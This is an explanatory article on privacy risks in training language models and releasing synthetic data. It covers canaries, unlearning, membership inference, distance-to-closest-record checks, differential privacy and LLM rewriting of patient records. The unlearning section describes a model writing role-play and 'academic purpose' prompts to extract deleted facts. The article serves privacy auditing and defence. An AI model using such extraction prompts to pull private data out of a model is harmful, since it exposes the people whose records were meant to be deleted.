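Most developers can take less demanding precautions before training, such as removing duplicates, which reduces the repetition that makes strings easy to memorise. In one of the Google audit's tests, the attacker looked for traces of canaries in text generated by the fine-tuned model. Among canaries written at a temperature of 2, the attack found 33 per cent of those that occurred ten times, but only 2.4 per cent of those that occurred three times. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the controls in both cases, so canaries that occurred three times were barely detectable.

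Deduplication also makes differential privacy more effective, because a secret with fewer copies gets a stronger guarantee. But deduplication can't protect a secret that occurs only once, and searching for exact duplicates misses near-copies. Even removing near-copies helped only modestly with the CIFAR-10 pictures.

Filtering removes sensitive strings before training. A program can search for anything that looks like a card number or an email address and delete it. If this works, the model can't memorise the string from that text. Carlini and colleagues recommend filtering whenever possible, but warn that no list of patterns will catch every typing error or unfamiliar format. Some secrets have no fixed format. Scrubbing patient records has the same problem.

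Carlini and colleagues also tried to find secrets without a list of patterns. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed any sentence to which one model assigned a much lower probability than the other. A secret in only one part should produce such a difference, because only the model trained on that part could have memorised it. The method missed some secrets, and it can't work when the same secret occurs in both parts.

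### Blocking outputs and deleting after training

A company can also leave the model as it is and block any output that matches its training data. Such a filter takes little compute and can stop long copied passages, but it works poorly for short secrets. A rule that blocks only matches of 50 tokens lets a phone number through, while a rule that blocks every short match would stop ordinary phrases. An exact filter can also miss a number written with different spacing or spelt out in words. If users can tell when the filter has blocked something, a block may confirm that a guessed number was in the training data. The filter also gives no protection once someone has the weights, because they can run the model without it.

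Unlearning is meant to change a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Most methods fine-tune the model to make the unwanted answers less likely and use a second set of examples to preserve its other abilities.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether unlearning really removes information from a model. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove the facts about two of them. The methods scored between 0.77 and 0.999 on a standard measure, where 1 means that the model closely resembles one never trained on those two authors. A second language model then wrote and revised prompts to draw out the deleted facts, for instance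 by adopting a role or claiming an academic purpose. By the researchers' measure, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of these attempts succeeded, compared with 87.5 per cent for a model with no unlearning.

The gap between the two tests is large, but the exact success rates are uncertain because the attack covered only 40 questions and a language model judged whether each answer revealed the deleted fact. A person checked ten of the model's judgements and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the model had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak.

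Some of the successes may also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the model reveals that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which it could have guessed from his name. Ruling out such guesses would require running the same attack on a model that had never been trained on the two authors.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) include this control and use details that are much harder to guess. They trained two open models on invented people's birth years, blood types, postcodes and nine-digit insurance numbers, then applied five unlearning methods. After one method, a model gave only nonsense when asked for the deleted postcodes, but an auditor who knew the format and could inspect the model's token probabilities recovered up to 97 per cent of them. That figure is only a rough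 estimate because it comes from five people's postcodes and includes credit for partly correct answers.

The other methods also left traces, although one resisted the simplest attack fairly well. Hu and colleagues found that settings that made recovery harder often damaged the model's other abilities. The auditor needed the model's probabilities, so the results matter most for models with public weights.

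The control was a model trained on the same data without the deleted details. Under the same attack, its answers stayed close to chance. Retraining without a record therefore removes it reliably, but retraining a large model after every deletion request is far too expensive. Removing a sensitive record before training costs much less.

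## Synthetic reviews and news: what leaks when only generated text is released

When an organisation keeps its model private and publishes only generated text, outsiders can learn about the training data only from that text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus and colleagues measured how much such text reveals.

### Reviews and news from Mistral-7B

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on two public datasets that stood in for private ones. SST-2 contains 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. AG News contains 120,000 news articles in four categories.

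For each dataset, the researchers prepared 1,000 canaries, most of them 50 words long. They planted about half in the training data, 12 times each, and kept the rest as matched controls. The model then generated as many reviews or articles as the original dataset contained, using ordinary prompts such as "This is a news article about Sport:". The generated text was realistic enough to be useful. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews correctly classified 91.5 per cent of real reviews, compared with 92.3 per cent for one trained on real reviews.

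An attacker scored every canary to try to tell the planted ones from the controls. The table shows the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen planted canary scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

| Type of canary | Reviews, with the model | Reviews, text only | News, with the model | News, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
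| Real reviews or articles | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.676 |
| Unusual generated text, ordinary label | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| Unusual generated text, special label | 0.999 | 0.682 | 0.999 | 0.672 |

The attack using only the text scored between 0.62 and 0.74, well above chance but far below the attack on the model. When limited to wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the controls, it identified 4 to 10 per cent of the planted canaries.

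The researchers also varied the number of copies of each canary. With 16 copies, the attack on the text worked about as well as an attack on the model with one or two. A canary therefore had to occur 8 to 16 times as often to be equally exposed through the text, so releasing only the text gives real protection, at least against this attack.

The attacker in these tests knew more than most outsiders would: the exact wording of each canary, the rest of the private dataset, the training settings and the prompts. This is reasonable for an audit, which should consider the worst case, but an outsider with only the released synthetic text would probably do worse with the same method.

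### Counting pairs of words

The most successful text-only attack counts pairs of neighbouring words. It estimates how likely one word is to follow another in the released text:

Pr(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

V is the number of different words in the released text. Adding 1 to each count gives word pairs that never occur a nonzero probability. The attacker multiplies the probabilities for every word pair in the canary.

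Suppose a canary contains the words "plot limps", and the released reviews use 10,000 different words, with "plot" occurring 100 times. The estimated probability that "limps" follows "plot" is 1/10,100 if the pair never appears in the reviews and 5/10,100 if it appears four times, so this pair alone can make the canary five times as probable. A 50-word canary has 49 such pairs, and many small increases can together produce a detectable one.

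Some canaries score highly just because they use common phrases. To correct for this, the researchers trained four reference models, each with half of the canaries in its training data, and generated text from each model. They then divided each canary's probability in the released text by its average probability in the reference texts.

Two other attacks looked for synthetic records that resembled the whole canary in wording or meaning, and reached an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.60. Longer runs of words didn't help either. On the reviews, the AUC fell from 0.62 with pairs to 0.58 with runs of three words and 0.53 with runs of four.

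About 685,000 words of synthetic reviews contained almost no long passages copied from the 50-word canaries. On average, 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared in the reviews when the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 when it had not. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases. A publisher searching the reviews for copied sentences would have found almost nothing, but the reviews still revealed something about which canaries were in the training data.

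The canary that the attack identified most confidently began as a film review and then repeated "Embed from Getty Images", a caption that websites place under photographs. The repeated caption appeared in the released text, but the longest stretch shared with the canary was 52 of its 296 characters. Two of the reference models had also trained on this canary, but the repeated caption did not appear in their text. Whether a string leaks can therefore vary between training runs, so finding no leak in one generated file is weak evidence that another has none.

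The word-pair attack worked better when the model generated more text, because the counts became more reliable. A publisher can therefore reduce this risk somewhat by releasing fewer records.

### Strange canaries leave the least trace

Meeus and colleagues varied the canaries' perplexity, a measure of average surprise per token, from that of ordinary prose up to about 100,000, which is typical of random tokens. The attack with access to the model improved steadily as perplexity rose. The attack that used only the generated text improved slightly at first, then got worse, and was close to guessing at the highest perplexities.

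The model had memorised these canaries best, yet they had the least effect on what it wrote. The reason is that a model can only repeat a memorised text in ordinary output if it first happens to begin it. The probability of generating a canary after an ordinary prompt is a product of two parts:

Pr(canary | prompt) = Pr(opening | prompt) × Pr(ending | prompt and opening)

Memorisation can make the model likely to complete a canary once it has the opening. An attacker with the model can supply the opening and measure this probability directly. In ordinary sampling, the model has to produce the opening itself. Tens of thousands of real reviews follow the same few prompts, so nearly all the probability goes to openings like theirs, and the model rarely starts a canary whose first word is unusual.

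The sampling method made this even less likely. At each step the researchers kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent, and discarded the rest. If a canary's first token was discarded, the model could not begin the canary, however well it had memorised the remainder.

This suggests a canary with an ordinary opening and a strange ending. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start generating text like the canary, and the strange ending gives it something distinctive to memorise. Meeus and colleagues built such canaries by taking the first words of a real record and having the original Mistral model continue them at a raised temperature. They kept the canaries' overall perplexity at about 31 and planted each one 16 times.

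| Ordinary words at the start | AUC, reviews | AUC, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| All (a real record) | 0.741 | 0.676 |

In both datasets, a mixed canary gave the best result. The evidence is much stronger for the reviews, where the AUC rose steadily from 0.673 to 0.760. With 1,000 canaries, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance, so the news results show no clear gain over canaries with no ordinary opening. The review results also do not show that mixed canaries leak more than real reviews.

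*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing private synthetic data, adopts the same explanation and concludes that released text needs specialised tests. Random strings work well for testing a model, but a tester who plants only these could find no trace of them in the released text and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

### A card number in a routine sentence

A card number in an email resembles the mixed canary because it follows ordinary text, such as "Please charge the hotel to my card", but the digits can't be predicted from that text.

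Suppose a company publishes 100,000 generated emails. One memorised text has an opening so unusual that the model produces it in only one email in a billion, but the model then completes the text half the time. The expected number of copies in the file is 100,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.5, or 0.00005. The sentence about the hotel begins one email in 10,000, and the model follows it with the customer's real card number 5 per cent of the time. The expected number of copies of the card number is therefore 0.5, which gives about a 39 per cent chance that it appears at least once. This is 10,000 times the expected number of copies of the first text, even though the model has memorised the card number less firmly.

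These figures are invented, and 5 per cent is high for a number that occurs only once in the training data. The model would also have to produce all 16 digits of the card number in order, and Meeus and colleagues found that long exact runs were very rare. Even then, a reader of the file would struggle to tell the real number from invented ones. But the example shows why being unusual gives a secret little protection when the sentence around it is routine.

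### Training an attack model on the released text

Counting word pairs is a simple attack, so its results set only a minimum for what a file reveals. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* describes a stronger attack, tested on synthetic versions of the Enron emails. The attacker fine-tunes the public Gemma 3 model on the released file and measures how much this raises the probability of each canary. A canary may slightly change the words and topics of thousands of generated emails, and fine-tuning on all of them is meant to combine these small changes in one model.

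The Google researchers trained an attack model on 100,000 generated emails, going through them five times. For every type of canary, this attack was far stronger than counting word pairs, and it needed no reference models. In some cases the attack model could even complete canaries, although it had been trained only on generated text. It did this best for canaries that were fluent emails written at a temperature of 0.8, and less well for older kinds, including short introductions filled in with random personal details such as a phone number.

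The results partly disagree with *The Canary's Echo* about how a canary's strangeness affects detection. In the membership test, the garbled emails written at a temperature of 3 were the easiest to detect. Sequences of random tokens were the hardest, as the earlier work would predict. The disagreement may be because the Google researchers sampled from all tokens, including the unlikely ones. The choice of attack also matters. When the attacker only counted word pairs, mixed canaries like those of Meeus and colleagues were easier to detect than the high-temperature emails, so a careful tester would plant several kinds of canary.

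The stronger attack narrowed the gap between releasing a model and releasing only its text, but with ten copies of each canary, attackers with access to the model still did much better than those with only the text.

### Personal details that reappear in the file

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how a publisher can test whether real people's details appear in the file. The test needs no canaries and no access to the model. The publisher randomly splits the private records in two, generates synthetic data from one half and sets the other half aside. A program then lists the names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar details that belong to only one record, and searches for them in the synthetic text. The half set aside is a matched control, and its matches show how many to expect without any leak.

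The researchers fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on three datasets containing invented personal details, once with ordinary training and once with DP-SGD at an ε of 10. They generated 100,000 records from each model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: matches with training half | Ordinary training: matches with half set aside | DP-SGD: matches with training half | DP-SGD: matches with half set aside |
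|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 | 271 | 15 | 11 |
| Panorama | 39 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 | 230 | 0 | 0 |

In the Finance data, a search for unique details from the training half would have found 492 apparent leaks. The two halves were about the same size, so roughly 271 of these would have been expected anyway, leaving about 220 unexplained. The difference is too large to be chance in this dataset and the other two. With DP-SGD, the two halves had about the same number of matches.

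Matches with the held-out half also fell sharply under DP-SGD, from 271 to 11 in Finance. Neither model had trained on those records, so privacy protection cannot directly explain the drop. The private model was probably worse at producing realistic details in general.

Unlike Meeus and colleagues, Amin and colleagues also found long copied runs. They looked for runs of 11 to 20 words that occurred in only one Finance record, and found 11,942 from the training half and 8,549 from the half set aside. These counts exaggerate the number of separate leaks, because one copied passage of 20 words contains 55 overlapping runs of these lengths. The high count for the half set aside suggests that much of the wording was predictable. Even so, the near absence of long runs in short film reviews doesn't hold for every kind of text.

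### Outliers in synthetic tables

Researchers attacked synthetic tables before synthetic text. In *Synthetic Data*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested the common claim that an artificial table can't expose anyone because no row belongs to a real person. They used US census records and Texas hospital records, and generated 1,000 synthetic rows from 1,000 real ones.

The attacker wants to know whether a particular person's row was in the original table. They have similar records from elsewhere and know which generator the publisher used. They train the generator many times, with and without the target row, and produce synthetic tables from each version. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two groups of tables using summary figures, such as averages, counts of each value and correlations between columns, and apply it to the published table.

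The researchers measured how much privacy each person gained from publishing synthetic data instead of the real table. A gain of 1 means the attacker learnt nothing about whether the person was in the table, and 0 means the attacker could detect this as reliably as with the real table. Five randomly chosen people had gains close to 1. Five people with unusual records, such as very high hospital charges, had much lower gains. In one attack on the Texas data, four of these five had an average gain below 0.8 across three generators. With a generator called CTGAN, one person's gain was below 0.005.

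The protection was also hard to predict. In the same attack, three of the unusual people had gains below 0.3 with CTGAN but up to 0.77 with the simplest generator. Changing the summary figures that the attacker used could expose a different person. An average over the whole table would have hidden all of this, because most people were well protected. But ten people per dataset are too few to estimate what share of a population is at risk.

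Strange records leaked most in these tables, whereas the strangest canaries left the least trace in synthetic reviews. The difference probably comes from how the data are generated. The simplest table generator fills each column separately, drawing each value as often as it occurs in the real data. If a value occurs once in 1,000 rows, it has about a 63 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 synthetic rows, and the generator doesn't have to produce an unusual opening first.

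### Distance to closest record

Attacks like these take a lot of computation, so many companies and researchers use a check that takes less, called distance to closest record (DCR). For each synthetic row, a program finds the most similar training row and measures the distance between them. A typical version adds up the differences in the numerical columns and adds one for each category that doesn't match, so a distance of zero means an exact copy.

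Some similarity between real and synthetic rows is expected, so the usual test compares the synthetic rows with real rows that the generator was not trained on. The table passes if

5th percentile of distances from synthetic rows to training rows ≥ 5th percentile of distances from held-out rows to training rows

*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes a related measure, the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training row than to any held-out row. If the training and held-out sets are the same size and the generator has not copied, the share should be close to 50 per cent. This check can detect a generator that copies most of its training data. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) recommends DCR as "quantitative and easily interpretable".

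The test can miss individual near-copies because it summarises the whole table. In a table of 1,000 rows, the 5th percentile depends on roughly the 50th smallest distance, so more than 40 rows could be near-copies of real people's records without affecting the result. Publishers often also count exact matches, but that count excludes a near-copy that differs in one column.

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compared the test with membership attacks on more than 10,000 synthetic tables, made by pairing each of three generators with each of three datasets. In seven of the nine pairings, every table passed DCR and two related tests. The attacks still detected some people's membership with an AUC above 0.8, and they worked just as well on tables that passed as on the full set. The average distance also showed no clear relationship with how well the attacks worked.

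Most of these attacks targeted people with unusual records, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 people in one census table to check whether the results applied more widely. The AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. Most people faced little risk from this attack, but the test did not detect the risk to the others. The researchers found similar problems with newer diffusion models for tables. All 20 synthetic tables passed DCR, but on most of them an attack using only generated data identified over 5 per cent of the training records tested without wrongly flagging any of the 200 controls.

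Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their country of origin. The value appeared in 92 per cent of the synthetic tables when CTGAN had trained on this person's row, and in none when it had not, so anyone who saw it could conclude that the person was in the data. DCR misses this leak because it treats a country that only one person comes from like any other category. The synthetic rows with this value differed from the person's row in many other columns, and other synthetic rows were closer to that person's row.

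The 2021 paper on holdout data warns that trying to fix a leak by deleting every synthetic row that matches a real one can itself reveal who is in the original data. Suppose a large synthetic table contains nearly every common combination of age, sex and district, but no 42-year-old women in one district. Readers who know about the filter have reason to think that such a woman was in the original data. Yao and colleagues also cite *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023), which showed that an attacker who can repeatedly query a generator and its similarity scores can reconstruct entire training records.

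Similarity can still be useful when a tester applies it to individual records and has good controls. Amin and colleagues had a Gemini model rewrite comments from the *New York Times* website, then measured how close each of the most unusual real comments was to its nearest rewritten one. They did the same for comments the model had not rewritten. Closeness separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.93, while a word-pair attack on planted canaries scored 0.51. On text from fine-tuned models, the same measure was barely better than chance at most, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53.

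### Why generated data keeps the guarantee

When a publisher trains the generator with differential privacy, the limit on any one record's influence also applies to the synthetic data.

Let A(D) be the model trained on dataset D, and let g be the procedure that turns a model into a synthetic file. Fix the random numbers that g uses, so that each model leads to exactly one file. For any set of files T, let S be the set of models that lead to a file in T. Getting a file in T is then the same event as getting a model in S, so for any dataset D′ that differs from D in one record,

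Pr[g(A(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(A(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

This is true whichever random numbers g uses, so it is true on average. T can be any set of files, such as all files containing a particular customer's card number. Computer scientists call this result the post-processing property. It also means that generating more records does not weaken the guarantee, although more records helped the word-pair attack on an ordinary model.

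The proof requires that g never use the private data again. A publisher breaks this condition by prompting the model with the openings of real emails, deleting synthetic rows that match real ones, or choosing the best of several synthetic files by comparing them with the original data. Each of these steps would need its own privacy protection.

Stadler and colleagues found such a mistake in two published programs for making differentially private tables. With an ε of 0.1, every person should have had a gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five unusual people in the Texas data had gains below 0.1. The programs took the range of each numerical column and the list of possible categories from the private data. A patient with the highest hospital bill extended the range, and the synthetic table showed the wider range. When the researchers supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of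 the unusual people got the promised protection. This fix is harder in practice because an organisation with a unique dataset may have no other source for the ranges.

### What private synthetic text loses

Differentially private text can resemble the original and still lose most of its facts. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts that a language model could not have learned beforehand. One dataset describes invented creatures called Geminon, and the other contains recent news. Each has about 200,000 training examples, and the main test questions cover facts that appear in roughly 200 or more records.

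The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 on each dataset, with and without differential privacy, and had it generate synthetic text. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on that text and asked it the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four-billion-parameter version.

| Text used to train the fresh copy | Geminon | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real text | 96.4 | 70.4 |
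| Synthetic text, no differential privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Synthetic text generated without differential privacy passed on nearly all the facts. With differential privacy at an ε of 10, the text passed on hardly any, and the model trained on synthetic news did worse than one with no extra training. The style was preserved much better. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles the original, and the Geminon text scored 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.73 at an ε of 10. A publisher who checked only the resemblance could easily release text that is of little use to anyone looking for facts.

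The guarantee does not require this loss, because it becomes very loose for a fact found in 200 records. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they tend to produce the largest gradients, and clipping shrinks those the most. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that a model trained privately on the original text, with no synthetic text in between, answered almost as badly. This suggests that most of the facts were lost during private training, before any text was generated.

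Facts found in only one Geminon record are closer to a personal secret. The model answered 2.1 per cent of questions about them after training on synthetic text made without differential privacy, 0.8 per cent after training on synthetic text made with it, and 0.9 per cent with no extra training. Very few of these facts leaked even without differential privacy, but a publisher can't tell in advance which ones will.

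Other ways of making private text may do better. In Private Evolution, a public model writes candidate texts, and the private data are used only in a noisy vote on which to keep. It did no better than an untrained model in Liu and colleagues' tests, probably because a model is unlikely to propose a fact it has never trained on. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) protects numerical summaries of the private texts' meaning and uses them to steer a diffusion language model. On two datasets, its text was more similar to the original and more useful for later tasks than text from Private Evolution or DP-SGD fine-tuning. This method is worth testing on the *ContinuousBench* questions, since a summary of a text's general meaning may not preserve its names and numbers.

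## Patient records rewritten by language models

In the *ContinuousBench* tests, private training preserved the style of the original text but lost most of its facts. A publisher can instead ask a language model to rewrite real records one at a time. This preserves the useful facts unless the model changes them, but it may also preserve the secrets. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested this method on medical records and compared it with scrubbing, DP-SGD and other ways of limiting what a model memorises.

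### An invented drug as the secret

For the experiment, a program called Synthea generated 5,000 artificial patient records, each with a name, address, Social Security number, date of birth, and lists of health problems and medicines. The researchers then built 100 canaries. For each one, they copied the health problems, medicines and demographic details of one of the 5,000 patients, made up a new identity and added a drug that does not exist, such as "Mabsartinib". A model is very unlikely to produce that name unless it has memorised it.

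The canaries formed five groups of 20. Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times in the training data, depending on its group. That makes 2,340 copies among 7,340 records, so almost a third of the training records contained a planted drug. Training went through the data twice.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in six ways:

- Direct fine-tuning used the records unchanged.
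- Scrubbing replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders before training. The researchers used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model made for this purpose.
- DP-SGD used the unchanged records with an ε of 8 and a δ of one in 100,000.
- Goldfish training left about a quarter of the tokens out of the loss.
- Plain rewriting had a language model paraphrase every record and keep every medical fact.
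- Privacy-aware rewriting told the language model to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and to leave common clinical information alone.

The researchers also tested both models without fine-tuning. The two main rewriters were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model that customers use over the internet, and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that anyone can download.

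### Two ways to ask for the drug

The verbatim test gives the model the original record up to the invented drug and measures the perplexity of the drug's name. An attacker would need the rest of the record to do this. The question-based test, which the researchers call semantic, needs only the patient's name and the drug's first letter. One of its questions is "Which medication starting with 'M' was prescribed to Royce851 Keeling91?" (Synthea puts numbers in its names.)

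Lower perplexity on a name means a worse leak, because the model is more likely to generate that name. If a name has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10 and the chance of generating the whole name is one in 1,000.

The researchers average the log probabilities over the canaries to get a single figure for each method, which can hide a leak that affects one patient. Suppose a model gives every token of 20 equally long drug names a probability of 0.0001, for a perplexity of 10,000. If it then memorises one name and gives each token in that name a probability of 0.9, the perplexity for the group falls only to about 6,300.

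The two tests also give different results where leaks are worst. Their results had a correlation of 0.85 across all the methods tried on gpt-oss-20b, but only 0.05 among methods with a verbatim perplexity below 100. A tester who used only one test could therefore misjudge a leaky model.

The researchers measured each model's capability by how well it predicted whole records that they had set aside, and the last medicine in such records.

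### How much each method leaked

Zhao and colleagues also ranked each planted drug against 6,300 unused names made in the same way. The table shows the planted drugs' average exposure and the share of them that ranked first. Exposure can reach 12.6 bits, and would average about 1.4 bits by chance.

| Method | Exposure, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Ranked first, Qwen | Ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
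| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.39 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 10.98 | 86% | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 10.76 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 8.90 | 53% | 37% |
| DP-SGD | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0% | 0% |
| Plain rewriting, GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 4.46 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting, GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 5% | 1% |
| Plain rewriting, Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 4.91 | 30% | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting, Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 4.03 | 24% | 6% |

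Direct fine-tuning produced the most capable models, but they leaked heavily. Given a record up to the drug, the Qwen model produced the drug 16 per cent of the time if it occurred once in the training data, and 99 per cent of the time if it occurred 64 times. The gpt-oss model needed more repetition, producing the drug about once in 37,000 tries if it occurred once, and in 69 per cent of tries if it occurred 64 times.

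Models trained with DP-SGD leaked least. Even a drug that occurred 64 times had a chance of leaking below one in 100 billion, about the same as without fine-tuning. But these models ranked below most of the others on capability. Privacy-aware rewriting with GPT-5.5 had an average exposure close to that of DP-SGD, and its capability scores differed only slightly from those of direct fine-tuning. The researchers therefore conclude that it offers the best balance between privacy and capability.

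Some failures don't show in the averages. After privacy-aware rewriting with GPT-5.5, five of the 100 drugs still ranked first in the Qwen model. A drug would rank first by chance about once in 6,300 cases, so luck can't explain five. Among the drugs that occurred 16 times, one had a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing in a single try, while the next most likely had a chance of about one in 100 billion.

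Repetition may explain some of these failures, because the rewriter handled each copy of a canary separately and could miss the drug in any of them. If it misses a detail in a fraction q of copies, the chance that at least one of k rewritten copies still contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, assuming the misses are independent. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 1 per cent for one copy and 47 per cent for 64 copies.

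### Why scrubbing left the drug in place

Scrubbing programs look for names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers, but not drug names. In the paper's most detailed example, the Privacy Filter replaced the patient's name, address and Social Security number but left everything else, including the invented drug and the full date of birth. The Qwen model then memorised the drugs about as well as after direct fine-tuning. On gpt-oss-20b, scrubbing ranked slightly below direct fine-tuning for privacy overall. The researchers suggest that identical placeholders made the records more uniform and the remaining details easier to learn.

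This comparison puts scrubbing at a disadvantage, because a scrubber for medical records should leave drug names in place for researchers who want to know what patients take. Scrubbing would probably have done much better if the planted secrets had been phone numbers. It is still a sensible first step, but it can't protect a patient whose medical details are distinctive.

### Stronger rewriters and a model as judge

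The privacy-aware instruction helps only if the rewriter can recognise a rare detail. When GPT-5.5 was the rewriter, the instruction cut average exposure in the Qwen model from 6.86 to 2.21 bits. With the small rewriter, exposure fell only from 7.85 to 6.94 bits, and about a quarter of the drugs still ranked first. Later versions of GPT-5 protected the drugs consistently better than earlier ones, although the fine-tuned models did not become steadily more capable. Letting the rewriter reason before writing generally helped, but more reasoning did not consistently improve the results. Summarising each record and then expanding the summary didn't reliably help either.

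To use GPT-5.5, a hospital would have to send the unprotected records to an outside company. It could instead run the small model on its own computers, but that model gave much less protection.

Comparing sets of rewrites by fine-tuning a model on each one takes a lot of compute, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each original beside its rewrite and score the rewrite for privacy and quality. The privacy scores put the sets in nearly the same order as verbatim perplexity did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore useful for choosing between rewriters, but a correct ranking doesn't show that any set is safe, because even the top-ranked set could leak. The test also covered only rewriters from OpenAI's GPT series, so the scores may be less reliable for others.

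The quality scores were misleading because the models tended to have lower measured capability when the judge had rated their training text more highly (correlation −0.64).

### How fair the comparison is

The planted secret suits the method that performed best, because that method tells the rewriter to replace rare details and the secret is a drug that nobody has heard of. Many real medical secrets are common, such as taking an antidepressant or testing positive for HIV. Either would cause trouble for a named patient, but a rewriter could reasonably keep it as common clinical information. The patient's privacy would then depend on the rewriter changing enough of the other details.

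The settings may also have put DP-SGD at a disadvantage. The other methods updated the weights after every four records, or about 3,670 times in two passes. DP-SGD used batches of about 512 records, so it made only about 29 updates in two passes. The DP-SGD models may have scored poorly on capability partly because they had hardly begun to learn, which could also explain some of their low exposure. Longer private training might have narrowed the gap, although it would have needed more noise to keep ε at 8.

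The formal guarantee doesn't explain all of DP-SGD's success either. For a drug that occurs in one record, it limits the chance that the model generates the drug's name to roughly one in 100,000, nearly all of which comes from δ. For a drug that occurs 64 times, it sets no useful limit. The low leakage at 64 copies is therefore an experimental result, as it is for rewriting.

Five of the six authors work at OpenAI, which made the best rewriter, the judge, the scrubber and one of the two fine-tuned models. OpenAI sells access to rewriting models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. There is no sign that this distorted the measurements, and OpenAI's scrubber performed badly. Other researchers can regenerate the artificial records and repeat the test. This would be worthwhile because all the experiments used a single random seed, so the researchers could not measure how much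 the results vary between training runs.

### Readers of the rewritten file

These figures are for models trained on the rewritten records. Zhao and colleagues did not attack the rewritten records themselves, and a hospital that publishes such records has to consider what a reader could learn directly from the file.

In plain rewriting, GPT-5.5's paraphrase of one canary kept the patient's name, address, Social Security number and invented drug. Models trained on such paraphrases rarely completed the drug names, probably because the wording around them had changed, but anyone who opened the file could read them.

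Privacy-aware rewriting removes far more, but much can remain. In the same example, the rewrite changed a 29-year-old called Lenora325 Daugherty83 into Melissa Hart, aged 42, with a new address, date of birth and Social Security number, and removed the invented drug. But it still listed 28 of the original 29 health problems and personal circumstances in the same order, mostly in similar words. They included a miscarriage, COVID-19 pneumonia, heart disease, unstable housing and a criminal record, reworded as "history of legal involvement". Most of these are common on their own, but a relative or colleague might recognise the combination.

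The replacement values need checking too. Synthea's Social Security numbers begin with 999, a prefix the US government never issues. GPT-5.5 replaced one with a number beginning with 624, which could belong to a real person.

Each rewritten record also has one source patient, whereas a record sampled from a trained generator usually draws on many. In Amin and colleagues' test on newspaper comments, the rewrites were close enough to their sources to reveal most of the unusual originals. Rewriting offers no formal guarantee against this, because differential privacy works by limiting how much the output depends on any one patient's data, and a rewritten record depends almost entirely on one patient's data.

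### Imatinib for a patient with tooth decay

The paper's shorter example concerns a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay who takes lisinopril (for blood pressure), a fluoride gel and Mabsartinib. The privacy-aware rewrite replaced Mabsartinib with 400 milligrams of imatinib, probably because both names end in "-tinib". Imatinib is a cancer drug used mainly for certain leukaemias and tumours of the digestive tract, but the rewritten record lists no cancer.

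The canary caused part of the problem, because the researchers had added a drug without a matching diagnosis. But the rewrite replaced an unknown name with a false medical fact that looks real. Someone counting people on imatinib would include this patient. A model trained on many such records could learn to associate cancer drugs with high blood pressure.

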